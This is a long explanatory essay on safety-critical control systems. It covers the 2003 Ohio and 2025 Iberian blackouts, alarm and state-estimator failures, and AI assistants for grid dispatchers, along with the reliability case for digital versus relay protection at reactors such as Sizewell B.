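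Instruments at substations measure voltage and power flow, detect whether each circuit breaker is open or closed, and send these readings to the control room every few seconds. The dispatchers' screens show the readings on diagrams of the network, and an alarm sounds when a breaker opens or a reading passes its limit.

Some readings are always wrong or missing. Suppose meters at a junction show 100 megawatts arriving on one line, and 61 and 36 leaving on two others. The power arriving must equal the power leaving, so at least one meter is wrong. A state estimator, software that infers the condition of the whole network from partial data, looks for flows that are physically possible and differ as little as possible from the readings. If the three meters are equally accurate, it minimizes the sum of the squared corrections, which gives 99 megawatts arriving and 62 and 37 leaving. If the third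 meter fails, the estimator can still infer a flow of 39 megawatts from the other two readings.

A real estimator does this for thousands of readings at once. It also needs data on which lines are connected. If that data is wrong for an important line, the estimator may find no set of flows that fits the readings.

Dispatchers also need to know what the next failure would do. Contingency analysis starts from the estimator's result and calculates whether the rest of the network would stay within its limits if any one line, transformer or generator were lost. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) write in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* that operators typically check for the loss of one element. If the estimator stops working, dispatchers also lose the contingency analysis, because it has no reliable starting point.

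### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout cut off about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio, in the area served by the utility FirstEnergy. A regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy and its neighbours. The main account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

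| Time | On the network | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | MISO's state estimator stops producing usable results |
| 13:31 | A generator at Eastlake, near Cleveland, shuts down | |
| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops |
| 14:41 to 14:54 | | FirstEnergy's main alarm server fails, then its backup |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm at FirstEnergy |
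| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line does the same | No alarm |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line does the same | No alarm, but a minute later operators realise that the alarms have failed |
| 16:04 | | MISO's estimator is back in full automatic operation |
| 16:05 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects and the cascade begins | |

MISO's trouble began when a line in Indiana went out of service. The estimator had no automatic link to that line's status and treated it as connected. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to find the problem, corrected it, and forgot to switch them back on. By the time someone noticed they were off, another line had gone out, in Ohio, and the estimator had the wrong status for that one too. The estimator returned to normal two minutes before the cascade.

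According to the task force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, one FirstEnergy operator was worried about low voltage by 13:13 and asked power stations for support. But dispatchers thought the voltages were consistent with past levels. After the Eastlake generator shut down, nobody at FirstEnergy ran a contingency analysis, which staff did only on demand.

The alarm software then stopped without warning, so the operators didn't know they needed to look for trouble themselves in the measurements still reaching their screens. When the servers failed, some screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Computer staff received automatic pages and restarted the servers at 15:08, but did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked.

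Other companies called FirstEnergy with evidence that something was wrong. American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, called to ask about the Star–South Canton line, which had briefly disconnected at 14:27. The utility called again at 15:19 to say its staff had confirmed the disconnection. FirstEnergy's operator answered that there had been no alarm, so he saw no problem. Shepard (2003), in *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout*, reported that MISO's coordinators also spoke to FirstEnergy at least three times as the trouble grew.

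The operators had no independent view of the grid to check these calls against. Many grid control rooms have a wall map that shows which major lines are in service, but FirstEnergy's did not. The operators recognised the failure after 88 minutes, because callers kept reporting events that did not appear on the operators' screens.

### A fault that three million hours had not exposed

FirstEnergy's alarms ran on a widely used control system from General Electric (GE). The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when two parts of a program act in a particular order. Similarly, if two clerks both read a balance of 100 from a shared ledger, then one adds 10 and the other adds 20, whoever writes last erases the other's entry. Programmers prevent this by letting only one process change shared data at a time.

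A coding error in GE's system let two processes change the same data at the same time, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. New events piled up behind it until the main server failed. The backup server took over the alarm program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. A backup server protects against broken hardware, but both servers were running the same stalled program, so this was a common-cause failure.

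The fault occurred only if the two processes collided within a few milliseconds. A GE manager, Mike Unum, told the journalist Kevin Poulsen in 2004 that the system had run for more than three million hours without triggering it. Engineers took about eight weeks to find the fault, and they reproduced it by adding delays to the program while feeding it alarms.

Three million hours without a failure puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about one per million hours. A hundred control rooms running all year accumulate 876,000 hours, so the record was compatible with nearly one failure a year among them. The calculation also assumes that a failure is equally likely in every hour. But two processes are presumably more likely to collide when many events arrive close together, which tends to happen when the network is in trouble and operators most need alarms.

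### Making missing information visible

An interface should show when its information is stale or missing, a more specific version of Bainbridge's demand that automation fail obviously. At FirstEnergy, an empty alarm list could mean that nothing had happened or that the software had stopped, and the operators had no way to tell which.

Designers can tell the two cases apart with a regular test, often called a heartbeat. Every minute, one program sends a harmless test event through the alarm software. A second program, on a different machine, checks that the event comes out and sounds its own warning if it does not. The second program should be as simple as possible and share little with the first, or one fault may stop both. For individual readings, the screen can show the time of the last update and change the colour of any value that is too old.

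A long gap between alarms can also be a sign that the alarm system has failed. If alarms arrive at random, on average once every five minutes, the chance of none in half an hour is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. A program could flag such a gap, but long gaps are normal on a quiet network, where the heartbeat is the better test.

TOP-010, a North American reliability standard that took effect in 2018, requires grid operators to have a monitor that notifies them when their alarm processor fails.

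A heartbeat might not have prevented the blackout. It would have given FirstEnergy most of an hour after the Harding–Chamberlin line failed to reduce the load on the remaining lines. The task force's modelling indicated that by about 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have stopped the cascade. With working alarms, the operators would have known about three lost lines, but they would still have had to decide to black out many of their own customers, and they were not well prepared to do that.

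The three lines touched trees while carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their rated load. This happened because FirstEnergy had not kept the trees beneath them short enough, and it had nothing to do with the alarms. NERC, the body that sets North American reliability rules, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a statement of cause in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). It held that the causes were decisions, actions and failures to act by people and organisations. The task force, by contrast, named inadequate situational awareness at FirstEnergy as the first of its three groups of causes. The two views are compatible, since people at FirstEnergy and its supplier had decided how to monitor the alarm software.

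Up-to-date readings can still give dispatchers false confidence if the model behind them is wrong. In Brazil in 2023, the loss of a single 500-kilovolt line set off a blackout that affected about 30 million people. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American electricity research institute EPRI, describes how poor models of generators had left the operator unaware of the risk. The software was running normally, so a heartbeat would not have helped. To catch such errors, engineers have to compare the model's predictions with how the network behaves after real disturbances.

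### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, excessive voltage caused the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal to collapse. It was the first blackout of this kind in Europe. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 specialists from grid companies and regulators to investigate. The panel's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) found no single root cause.

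Grid operators control voltage with reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. Lightly loaded lines supply it. Large generators can adjust within seconds how much they absorb. Operators can also connect shunt reactors, coils that absorb a roughly fixed amount.

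Shortly after noon, power oscillated across the grid in two episodes. Dispatchers in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines, and the oscillations died down. But these measures left lines more lightly loaded, which pushed up the voltage. Spanish dispatchers had also disconnected some reactors because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations.

By 12:32 the voltages were below 420 kilovolts, within the normal European range, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, but they then began to rise. At 12:32:57 protective equipment disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts were lost at 12:33:16 and 928 in the next two seconds. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. At 12:33:19, 22 seconds after the first disconnection,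 Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.

### What a better display could have changed

No display could have enabled a person to stop the cascade during those 22 seconds. Mussi and colleagues call the moment by which an action must begin the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action takes. If connecting a reactor takes two minutes from decision to effect, dispatchers had to decide by 12:30:57 to lower the voltage before the transformer disconnected, and the final rise had not started by then. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and the panel found that manual switching was too slow to connect the rest.

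Manual switching was a limitation of the equipment. About half of the comparable devices in France switch automatically, according to EPRI. In Sweden in 2022, an automatic scheme switched 35 such devices in quick succession after a seven-second fault and helped prevent a collapse. The panel recommended that Spain also control its reactors automatically.

Rules for generators were also at fault. Spanish wind and solar plants had to keep reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they absorbed less of it when their output fell, regardless of the voltage. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, the same level at which some generators were entitled to disconnect. Some generators disconnected at lower voltages because their owners had set the protection wrongly. Emergency systems cut off customers as designed, but engineers had designed them for a shortage of generation,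 and losing demand during an overvoltage tends to raise the voltage further.

Earlier in the day, the dispatchers had also lacked important information. pv magazine, summarising the final report, wrote that they had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system required from generators and what it received. Several conventional generators were not meeting their obligations. A display of the gap could have shown the dispatchers which power stations to telephone, and that they had less control over the voltage than they had planned for. The dispatchers also could not see most rooftop solar panels, some of which disconnected as the voltage rose. The panel recommended making reserves of reactive power visible in real time, and Enlit reports that it also asked for alarms suited to rapid changes in voltage. An alarm based only on the voltage level would not have sounded at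 12:32.

The pace of the work probably made the dispatchers' picture of the grid worse. EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions that morning. In one ten-minute period, dispatchers disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the settings of a direct-current link. Contingency analysis typically runs every five to 15 minutes. At that pace, dispatchers would take 12 to 36 actions between runs, so the results would quickly be out of date. EPRI notes that the public reports do not identify which of these tools the Spanish control room had or include their results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tools gave a warning.

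Dispatchers knew that the south was short of generators able to control voltage. One of two generators scheduled to support the southwest had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had scheduled a replacement. EPRI listened to recordings of calls in which the dispatchers discussed the shortage with a distribution company and gave the market's merit order, which ranks power stations by price, as an obstacle to bringing on more. It is unclear from the recordings whether the dispatchers thought they were allowed to depart from that order, and a clearer screen would not have settled who had the authority to pay for another power station.

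Responsibility remains in dispute. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, blamed generators that did not provide the voltage control the rules required, and argued that reactors could not make up for the shortfall. EPRI put more weight on the grid operator's own practices and asked why dispatchers had not started fast-responding hydroelectric plants between 11:06 and 12:32. Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, which relied on the panel's interim factual report. Both criticisms are consistent with the panel's findings, but the panel did not assign liability.

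There had also been warnings. On 22 April, voltages in the southwest rose by about 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes, and some customers and generators disconnected. Two days later, voltages fell similarly fast. EPRI could not tell from the public reports whether anyone had treated these events as a serious risk.

### AI assistants for dispatchers

Mussi and colleagues, who include staff of grid companies, describe how dispatchers deal with an overloaded line. The dispatchers think of a remedy, such as changing how lines connect at a substation, and test it in a simulation before trying another. They have many possible actions and little automated help in choosing one. Mussi and colleagues propose an AI assistant that suggests actions and learns from the operator's responses.

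One such tool, GridOptions, has reached a working control room. Developed at the Dutch grid company TenneT, it offers operators several plans for relieving congestion, and the operators choose among them and carry them out themselves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls it one of the first AI decision-support tools to reach a working control room and describes this use of AI as still at a very early stage. The tool still has to be connected to other control room software and extended from planning towards real-time operation.

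Other projects use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) surveys several. GAIA advises dispatchers, who make the final decision. X-GridAgent and GridMind turn requests in ordinary language into calculations run by conventional network software, so the language model does not guess the numbers. Grid-Agent looks for breaches of voltage and line limits and works out how to correct them. PowerChain analyses data from real utilities, which is a more realistic test than using invented data but is still not live operation.

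Picault and Goubet (2026) propose a more modest use in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*. Their assistant would run series of simulations for engineers and help trainees explore how a grid behaves without first mastering every program. They expect it to save significant time. Mistakes in a planning study are also easier to catch than mistakes in live control.

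These projects give more evidence of what the software can produce than of how people perform with it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* treats it as an open question how much GridOptions improves operators' decisions, learning and trust. GridOptions has been used in a control room, which shows that operators can fit it into their work, but not that it helps them relieve congestion faster or make fewer mistakes. To find that out, researchers would have to give the same scenarios to crews with and without the assistant, then compare the time taken and the state of the network afterwards.

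Some scenarios should involve problems the assistant was not built for. For example, reconnecting a line can relieve congestion but also raise the voltage, as Spanish dispatchers found. Other scenarios should give the assistant bad data. MISO's estimator went wrong because it had the wrong status for one line. An assistant that started from the same estimate could recommend a plan that looks sensible but doesn't fit the real network. The trial should record whether the crew notices the problem before carrying out the plan.

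## Is it safer to keep proven control equipment or adopt newer computers?

Replacing a system that shuts down a reactor or carries radar data to controllers is much harder to undo than adopting an AI assistant, which a grid company can stop using the next day if it dislikes it. But nuclear plants and air traffic centres outlast their electronics, so their owners repeatedly have to choose between old equipment whose faults they know and new computers that they can only test.

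### The case for keeping what works

Many older protection systems use relays, which are switches that a small current opens or closes. Engineers know that relays fail when their contacts corrode or weld together, or when their coils burn out. Maintenance staff can replace relays before they wear out, and designers can arrange circuits so that the most common failures shut the plant down instead of leaving it unprotected. An owner with 30 years of records also knows how often each type of failure happens.

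Software fails because of design mistakes, not wear, and these mistakes can stay hidden until an unusual combination of inputs arrives. In the 1990s a study group examined this problem for the UK's nuclear safety authorities. The group favoured the use of computers but concluded in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) that engineers must assume that even fairly small programs contain design faults.

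A successful test also proves less about a program than about a machine. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program may handle inputs of 9 and 11 correctly and fail on 10. For the same reason, engineers cannot give software a safety margin, as they do when they make a beam twice as strong as necessary. A small correction can affect any part of a program, so its earlier service record may no longer apply. The record may not apply in a new setting either. The Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because software reused from Ariane 4 could not handle flight conditions that its designers had not allowed for.

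Common-cause failure is the strongest reason for caution. Suppose a reactor has four protection channels and shuts down when any two of them call for it. If each channel fails independently on one demand in 100, three or more will fail together, preventing shutdown, on only about four demands in a million. But if all four run the same program, and a fault in it prevents shutdown on one demand in 10,000, that fault alone will cause about 25 times as many failures. Adding more copies of the computer would not help, because they would all have the same fault. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell 'B' reactor protection system*, found that common-cause failures, rather than random breakdowns, limited the reliability that the owner of the Sizewell B nuclear station in England could claim.

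Designers are also more tempted to add functions to a computer system than to a relay system, which becomes bulky and expensive as it grows. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, accepted that this constraint might make hardware designs more dependable. Replacing equipment also makes experienced operators beginners again, as happened with the first A320 crews.

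### Three billion hours without a failure

A common target for the most critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

The 95% bound for simulator crews who all succeed also gives the testing time this target needs if hours replace crews. If a system fails at random at a constant rate λ, its chance of running T hours without failing is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives T ≈ 3/λ, or about 3 billion hours without a failure for a rate of one failure per billion hours.

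A reactor's shutdown system is idle most of the time, so engineers count its failures per demand. Supporting a rate of one failure in 10,000 demands requires about 30,000 successes in a row under the same bound. In the table, each simulated demand takes five minutes, about as long as a test took at Sizewell B.

| Target | Failure-free testing needed for 95% confidence | Time on one test rig | Time on 1,000 rigs |
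|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in a million hours | 3 million hours | 342 years | 125 days |
| 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years | 342 years |
| 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands | 10 days | 15 minutes |
| 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 104 days | 2.5 hours |
| 1 failure in 10 million demands | 30 million demands | 285 years | 104 days |

These figures assume that nothing fails. After one failure, testers would need about 4.7 billion hours in total to support a rate of one failure per billion hours. If they correct the fault, they have a new program and must either start again or argue that the correction did no harm. Evidence from airline service also accumulates slowly. The 1,000 aircraft in Littlewood and Strigini's example would fly about 100 million hours in 30 years, a thirtieth of what testers need even if nothing fails.

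In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar result by calculating how long testers should expect to wait for a first failure. If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, 10,000 copies running day and night would take 114 years on average to produce a failure.

Finding and correcting faults is a slow way to reach very high reliability, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first correction to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 corrections to reach the airliner target, and testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems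 in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

A good development process offers some reassurance, but less than its supporters tend to claim. If a method has produced ten very reliable systems in ten attempts, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11/12 chance that the next system will also be very reliable. The chance that it won't be is about 8%, even if the new project closely resembles the earlier ones.

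The software may still be good. Littlewood and colleagues noted that some aircraft software had run for years in hundreds of aircraft without failing. But regulators have to decide whether to approve software before it has such a record. *Design for Validation*, a paper on digital flight systems, quotes an official of the UK's Civil Aviation Authority who conceded that the authority could not fully verify the A320's software, although it had certified the aircraft.

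The practical limit has also moved because fast, cheap computers have made much longer simulated tests feasible, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in a review of the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Testers then have to worry more about whether their equipment generates realistic demands and detects wrong answers. Littlewood and Strigini also denied setting a fixed limit for all software, since a few lines of code in a reactor's shutdown system are much easier to assess than an air traffic network. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, but that this is unlikely to be practical in every case.

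### Would two different programs be safer?

Engineers have tried to get around the limit by having separate teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion, which would be more than good enough.

Programmers working separately may still make similar mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so a case that confuses one team is likely to confuse another, even if the teams never speak.

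Butler and Finelli showed how easily testers could miss this. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably produce no joint failure. Testers who then assumed independence would estimate the joint failure rate at about three in 100 million hours, less than 1/300 of the true rate.

Separate versions can still be worth having, because they improved reliability in the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed, though by much less than if they had failed independently. There is better reason to expect a backup to fail separately if it uses different technology or measures something different. But if the engineers who specified both systems misunderstood the plant, both may fail to handle the same event.

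### How Sizewell B's computers won approval

Sizewell B, which began generating in 1995, was the first British reactor to depend on computers for its main protection system. According to Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, many regulators wanted the total frequency of radioactive releases from a plant to stay below about once in a million years. Some faults, such as losing the water supply to the steam generators, can happen up to ten times a year, so protection against them has to fail less than once in 10 million demands.

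The owner relied on two systems to achieve this. It claimed a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands for the computers and one in 10,000 for a hard-wired backup. If the two fail independently, both would fail on one in 10 million demands.

According to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament's debates, a minister said that the computers would protect against all faults and the backup only against the more likely ones. Limiting the backup this way is sensible. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 years and the computers fail one in every 1,000 times they are needed, the plant will face that fault without protection about once in 10 million years. A fault that occurs every year needs both systems to reach the same figure.

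The regulator, then called the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, would not let the software operate until the owner had made an acceptable safety case, as another parliamentary answer in Hansard's *Sizewell B* explains. The inspectorate did not consider any numerical test of software reliability conclusive, so it asked for several lines of evidence:

- The developers had to follow recognised standards and trace each requirement through the design to the finished program.
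- Independent engineers had to analyse the program and check that the code in the computers matched the code that the programmers had written.
- The complete system had to respond correctly to simulated plant conditions that varied at random.

Welbourne puts the effort at 250 person-years for about 100,000 lines of code, or roughly two lines per person per working day. Littlewood and colleagues considered this very expensive for a fairly modest claim. However, the claim was modest enough to test. About 4,600 demands without a failure would support a failure rate below one in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence, and the test would take 16 days at five minutes per demand. Supporting a rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take 46,000 demands without a failure, or about 160 days.

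The approval depended on a limited claim and a backup without software, so it did not show that software can be extremely reliable. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini observed that plans for a newer British reactor, the UK EPR, called for a protection system that would fail only once in a billion demands, a requirement 100 times stricter than at Sizewell B. They saw no matching progress in how engineers could demonstrate such reliability.

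### The case for replacing old equipment

The figures above also weaken the case for keeping old equipment. No relay system has completed 3 billion hours of testing, and the engineers who approved the first ones seldom had to estimate the risk from design mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that using hardware instead of software is no solution in most cases, because hardware that does an equally complicated job can contain equally subtle mistakes.

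Old equipment also fails more often as its insulation cracks and its contacts wear, so its earlier service record can understate the current failure rate. When the original supplier stops making a part, the owner has to buy old stock, take parts from other equipment or pay someone to copy them. A copied part may differ from the original in ways that nobody notices. The engineers who understood the system retire, and their successors may have only incomplete drawings. Bainbridge had a similar fear about operators, that later generations would lack the skills of the first.

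Weak diagnostics are a further risk, because a relay that should close in an emergency may be stuck for weeks before anyone finds out. Suppose a protection channel breaks down once in ten years on average, and staff test it every month. A breakdown stays hidden for about half a month on average, so the channel is out of action about 0.4% of the time. If a computer tests itself every hour and a repair takes eight hours, the figure is about 0.01%. At Buncefield, nothing in the control room showed that the switch meant to stop the flow of petrol could not work.

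Self-tests find broken parts but not design mistakes, so this 40-fold improvement does not apply to the risk that worries supporters of proven equipment. The improvement is still real, and supporters of new equipment can fairly complain that safety reviews examine the new risk in great detail and may hardly examine the old one.

Computers can also provide better protection. Welbourne explains that hard-wired systems approximate complicated safety limits with straight lines, so they need wide margins, while a computer can calculate the actual limit continuously. Computers also take up less space and need fewer cables, which matters in Russian-designed reactors whose cable routes are already full. Littlewood and colleagues list more sophisticated monitoring as another benefit. Keeping older computers can also make software worse. Some spacecraft use them because certifying new ones is slow,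 and Littlewood and Strigini suggest that their limited memory keeps programmers from using better methods.

Supporters of newer computers can point to good experience in service, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Welbourne reports 100 plant-years of successful operation for the computerised protection of 20 French reactors. If each reactor had needed that protection once a year, this would be 100 successes, which alone could not support a claimed failure rate below 3%. He also cites a British plant where engineers never changed the control software after handover because of a programming error, but changed it many times because requirements changed, which is less encouraging about how the requirements were written.

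Supporters of newer computers can also cite British law, which requires owners to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Owners may therefore have to justify a decision not to install safer equipment. Ashmore warns that engineers who merely follow a standard when they could have measured the software's reliability may miss chances to reduce risk.

### Newark and the ageing US air traffic system

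Air traffic control shows that delaying replacement can leave an agency with equipment that is hard to maintain. In September 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the FAA had rated 51 of its 138 air traffic systems unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable. The reasons included shortages of spare parts and of money for maintenance. Some of the planned replacements were more than ten years away.

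On 28 April 2025, controllers in Philadelphia who guide aircraft into and out of Newark, near New York, lost their radar and radios for up to about 90 seconds. The main telecommunications line had failed, and the backup did not take over. Nobody was hurt, but several controllers took leave for trauma, and airlines delayed or cancelled hundreds of flights. The radar failed again for about 90 seconds early on 9 May. Two days later, after another communications problem, the FAA slowed traffic at Newark while it checked that the backup was working.

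Officials blamed old copper lines, and the FAA began to replace them with fibre. But the FAA had also contributed to the problem in July 2024, when it moved responsibility for Newark's traffic from Long Island to Philadelphia, partly because it could not find enough controllers in New York. The radar data still came through Long Island, so the controllers then depended on a long connection. Newark suggests that it is risky both to neglect old equipment and to change how people use it without checking that the backup still works.

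In May 2025 the US government announced a plan to replace radars, radios, telecommunications lines and control centre equipment across the country by the end of 2028. Congress provided $12.5 billion that July, and the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, said the work would need billions more. In December 2025 the FAA chose Peraton to manage the programme, and in January 2026 it selected RTX and Indra to replace up to 612 radars by the summer of 2028.

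The schedule is very short for replacing a system that has to keep running, and earlier replacements of US air traffic equipment ran years late. Some of the work poses little risk to the controllers' task, such as replacing copper lines with fibre, which can carry the same radar picture. Engineers can run both until they trust the new line. But new workstations or software could change how controllers notice and resolve conflicts, so they need trials with crews, and a fixed deadline will create pressure to shorten those trials.

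### What regulators ask for

Nuclear regulators have mostly accepted computers on condition that something else can do the job if the computers fail, but have differed over what that backup should be. The table uses figures from Welbourne and from Littlewood and colleagues, and its last column assumes complete independence.

| Plant | First system | Second system | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
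| French 1,300-megawatt reactors | Computers, 1 in 10,000 | A different type of computer, for the more frequent faults only, 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Darlington, Canada | Computers, 1 in 10,000 | Different computers that shut down the reactor in another way, 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Sizewell B, UK | Computers, 1 in 1,000 | Hard-wired equipment, 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Darlington has the best claimed figure, but that figure also depends most on two sets of software failing independently. The Canadian regulator had doubts late in the project and required much more evidence, including about 10,000 successful simulated shutdowns. On their own, these tests show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about three in 10,000, which is weaker than the claim. Littlewood and colleagues thought regulators should not believe claims of extremely high reliability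 that depended on two software systems being completely independent.

They also recommended limiting complexity. Designers should leave out unnecessary functions, keep the most critical ones separate from the rest, and consider a very simple backup, because only a very simple design can plausibly be free of some kinds of mistake. Where several channels run identical software, they endorsed the UK practice of never claiming better than one failure in 100,000 demands, however good the evidence looks. *Computer Based Safety Systems*, a guide from Britain's present regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still has a separate principle for software. Owners must show that the developers worked to a high standard and that independent checks of the finished system support their claim.

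The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its policy on common-cause failure in digital systems in May 2023. Applicants still have to identify where one fault could disable several protective functions and show that the plant would remain adequately safe. Under the 1993 policy, they usually did this by providing a different means of performing the affected functions. They can now also use risk estimates to argue that another measure is sufficient.

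The policy calls for control room displays and manual controls that would still work if the digital system failed, so that operators can start the most important safety functions themselves. Operators therefore have to stay familiar with equipment they may almost never use, like the conventional panel behind the N4 workstations.

In September 2022, Constellation applied to replace several separate analogue protection systems at both reactors of its Limerick plant in Pennsylvania with a single digital one. The change would remove many ageing parts and make testing easier. It would also put functions that could previously fail separately on the same software, so the safety argument depends heavily on how well the backup covers them.

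### Control rooms that are half old and half new

Most American plants have not replaced all their control equipment at once. Mortenson and Boring's *Performance Shaping Factors as Operator Performance Measures for Validation* describes a survey in which US utilities expected to modernise their control rooms only partly, replacing one system at a time during planned shutdowns and usually starting with systems that are not essential to safety. Operators would get used to the new screens long before needing them in an emergency, and the utility could learn from each step.

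Replacing equipment in stages creates a different control room at each stage. If a plant replaces six systems, one at each shutdown, and shuts down every two years, its operators will work with five temporary combinations over ten years. Each may have its own alarm colours, ways of acknowledging a warning and places to look for a reading. Trials of the finished room do not cover these temporary combinations, and Mortenson and Boring note that some upgrades are too small to require a formal NRC review of the interface.

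They also describe an inexpensive way to test a single step. Operators from the Robinson plant in South Carolina spent a day on a simulator with their existing turbine controls, working through a start-up, a leak in a steam generator tube, a rapid reduction in power and some minor faults. The next day they went through the same four scenarios with pictures of the new screens and described what they would look for and do. Operators cannot discover a slow screen or a confusing sequence of alarms from pictures, but they can notice missing information while the designers can still add it easily.

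The mixed evidence on new interfaces is another reason to replace equipment gradually. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) describes a flight simulator study in which pilots made more mistakes with computer checklists than with paper ones. In a second experiment, eight pairs of licensed reactor operators made fewer errors with computer procedures but took significantly longer to start responding. An owner who replaces everything at once may not be able to tell which changes helped and which made things worse.

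The council nevertheless opposed waiting for complete guidance, which might never arrive. It recommended following reliable guidelines where they exist, then building prototypes and testing them with users, as most other industries did.

### AI in nuclear control rooms

Littlewood and colleagues advised against using neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems, for functions that need very high reliability. They objected that such software can behave unpredictably and that its recommendations are hard to check. They were more open to software that advises operators, if operators can check the advice before acting on it.

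US rules still broadly fit that division. Only licensed operators may handle a reactor's controls, and staff need a licensed operator's knowledge and consent to use other equipment that affects the reactor's power. The rules do not single out AI. Plants already have automatic controls that the NRC has reviewed as part of their design, and an AI controller for a safety function would have to meet the same requirements on reliability and common-cause failure. In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the NRC describes possible uses ranging from software that gives people information to machines that act without them, and it expects to review uses more closely as people have less control.

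Early uses of generative AI in nuclear plants have not involved the controls. In 2024 the Diablo Canyon plant in California began introducing a tool that helps staff search its technical documents. The tool cannot operate the reactor, although a wrong search result can still mislead staff.

An AI adviser would be hard to approve for a safety function even if it performed well. Testers could run 30,000 simulated demands without examining its internal workings, but the result would apply only to that version, and retraining would produce a new one. Requiring an operator to approve each suggestion might not solve the problem either. The National Research Council compared this kind of confirmation to a dead man's switch, which shows that the operator is alive but not that they understand what is happening.

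### Where the two sides really disagree

Careful people on both sides accept that large programs contain faults, that testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and that a backup of a different design is valuable. They disagree mainly about what to compare new equipment with. Those who want to keep the old equipment ask whether the new system has been shown to meet a target, while those who want to replace it ask whether the new system is likely to be better than the old one.

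A new protection system that will probably be more reliable than the old one can still be the riskier choice. Suppose the old system fails on one demand in 1,000. Engineers expect the new one to fail on one in 5,000, but they admit that it may contain a serious mistake that would raise the rate to one in 100. If the chance of such a mistake is 5%, the new system's average failure rate is 0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.7 in 1,000, so it is the better choice. If the chance is 10%, the average is about 1.2 in 1,000, and the old system is better. The average failure rates are equal when the chance is about 8%.

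Engineers can easily disagree over whether there is a 5% or a 10% chance that the new system would fail on one demand in 100, and no theory will settle it. But a system that unreliable has only a 5% chance of passing 300 realistic tests. If the new system passes them all, an engineer who began at 10% should lower the estimate to about 0.6% and support the replacement. Choosing between two systems can take far less testing than proving that one of them is nearly perfect, which could take centuries.

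The example assumes that owners know how often the old system fails, and they often don't. It also treats each plant separately. If 50 plants install the same software, one mistake in it could affect all of them, while 50 ageing relay systems are more likely to fail at different times. A plant owner may reasonably accept a small chance of a serious mistake when a national regulator would not, even if they agree on every number.

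## Which interface designs help with events nobody foresaw?

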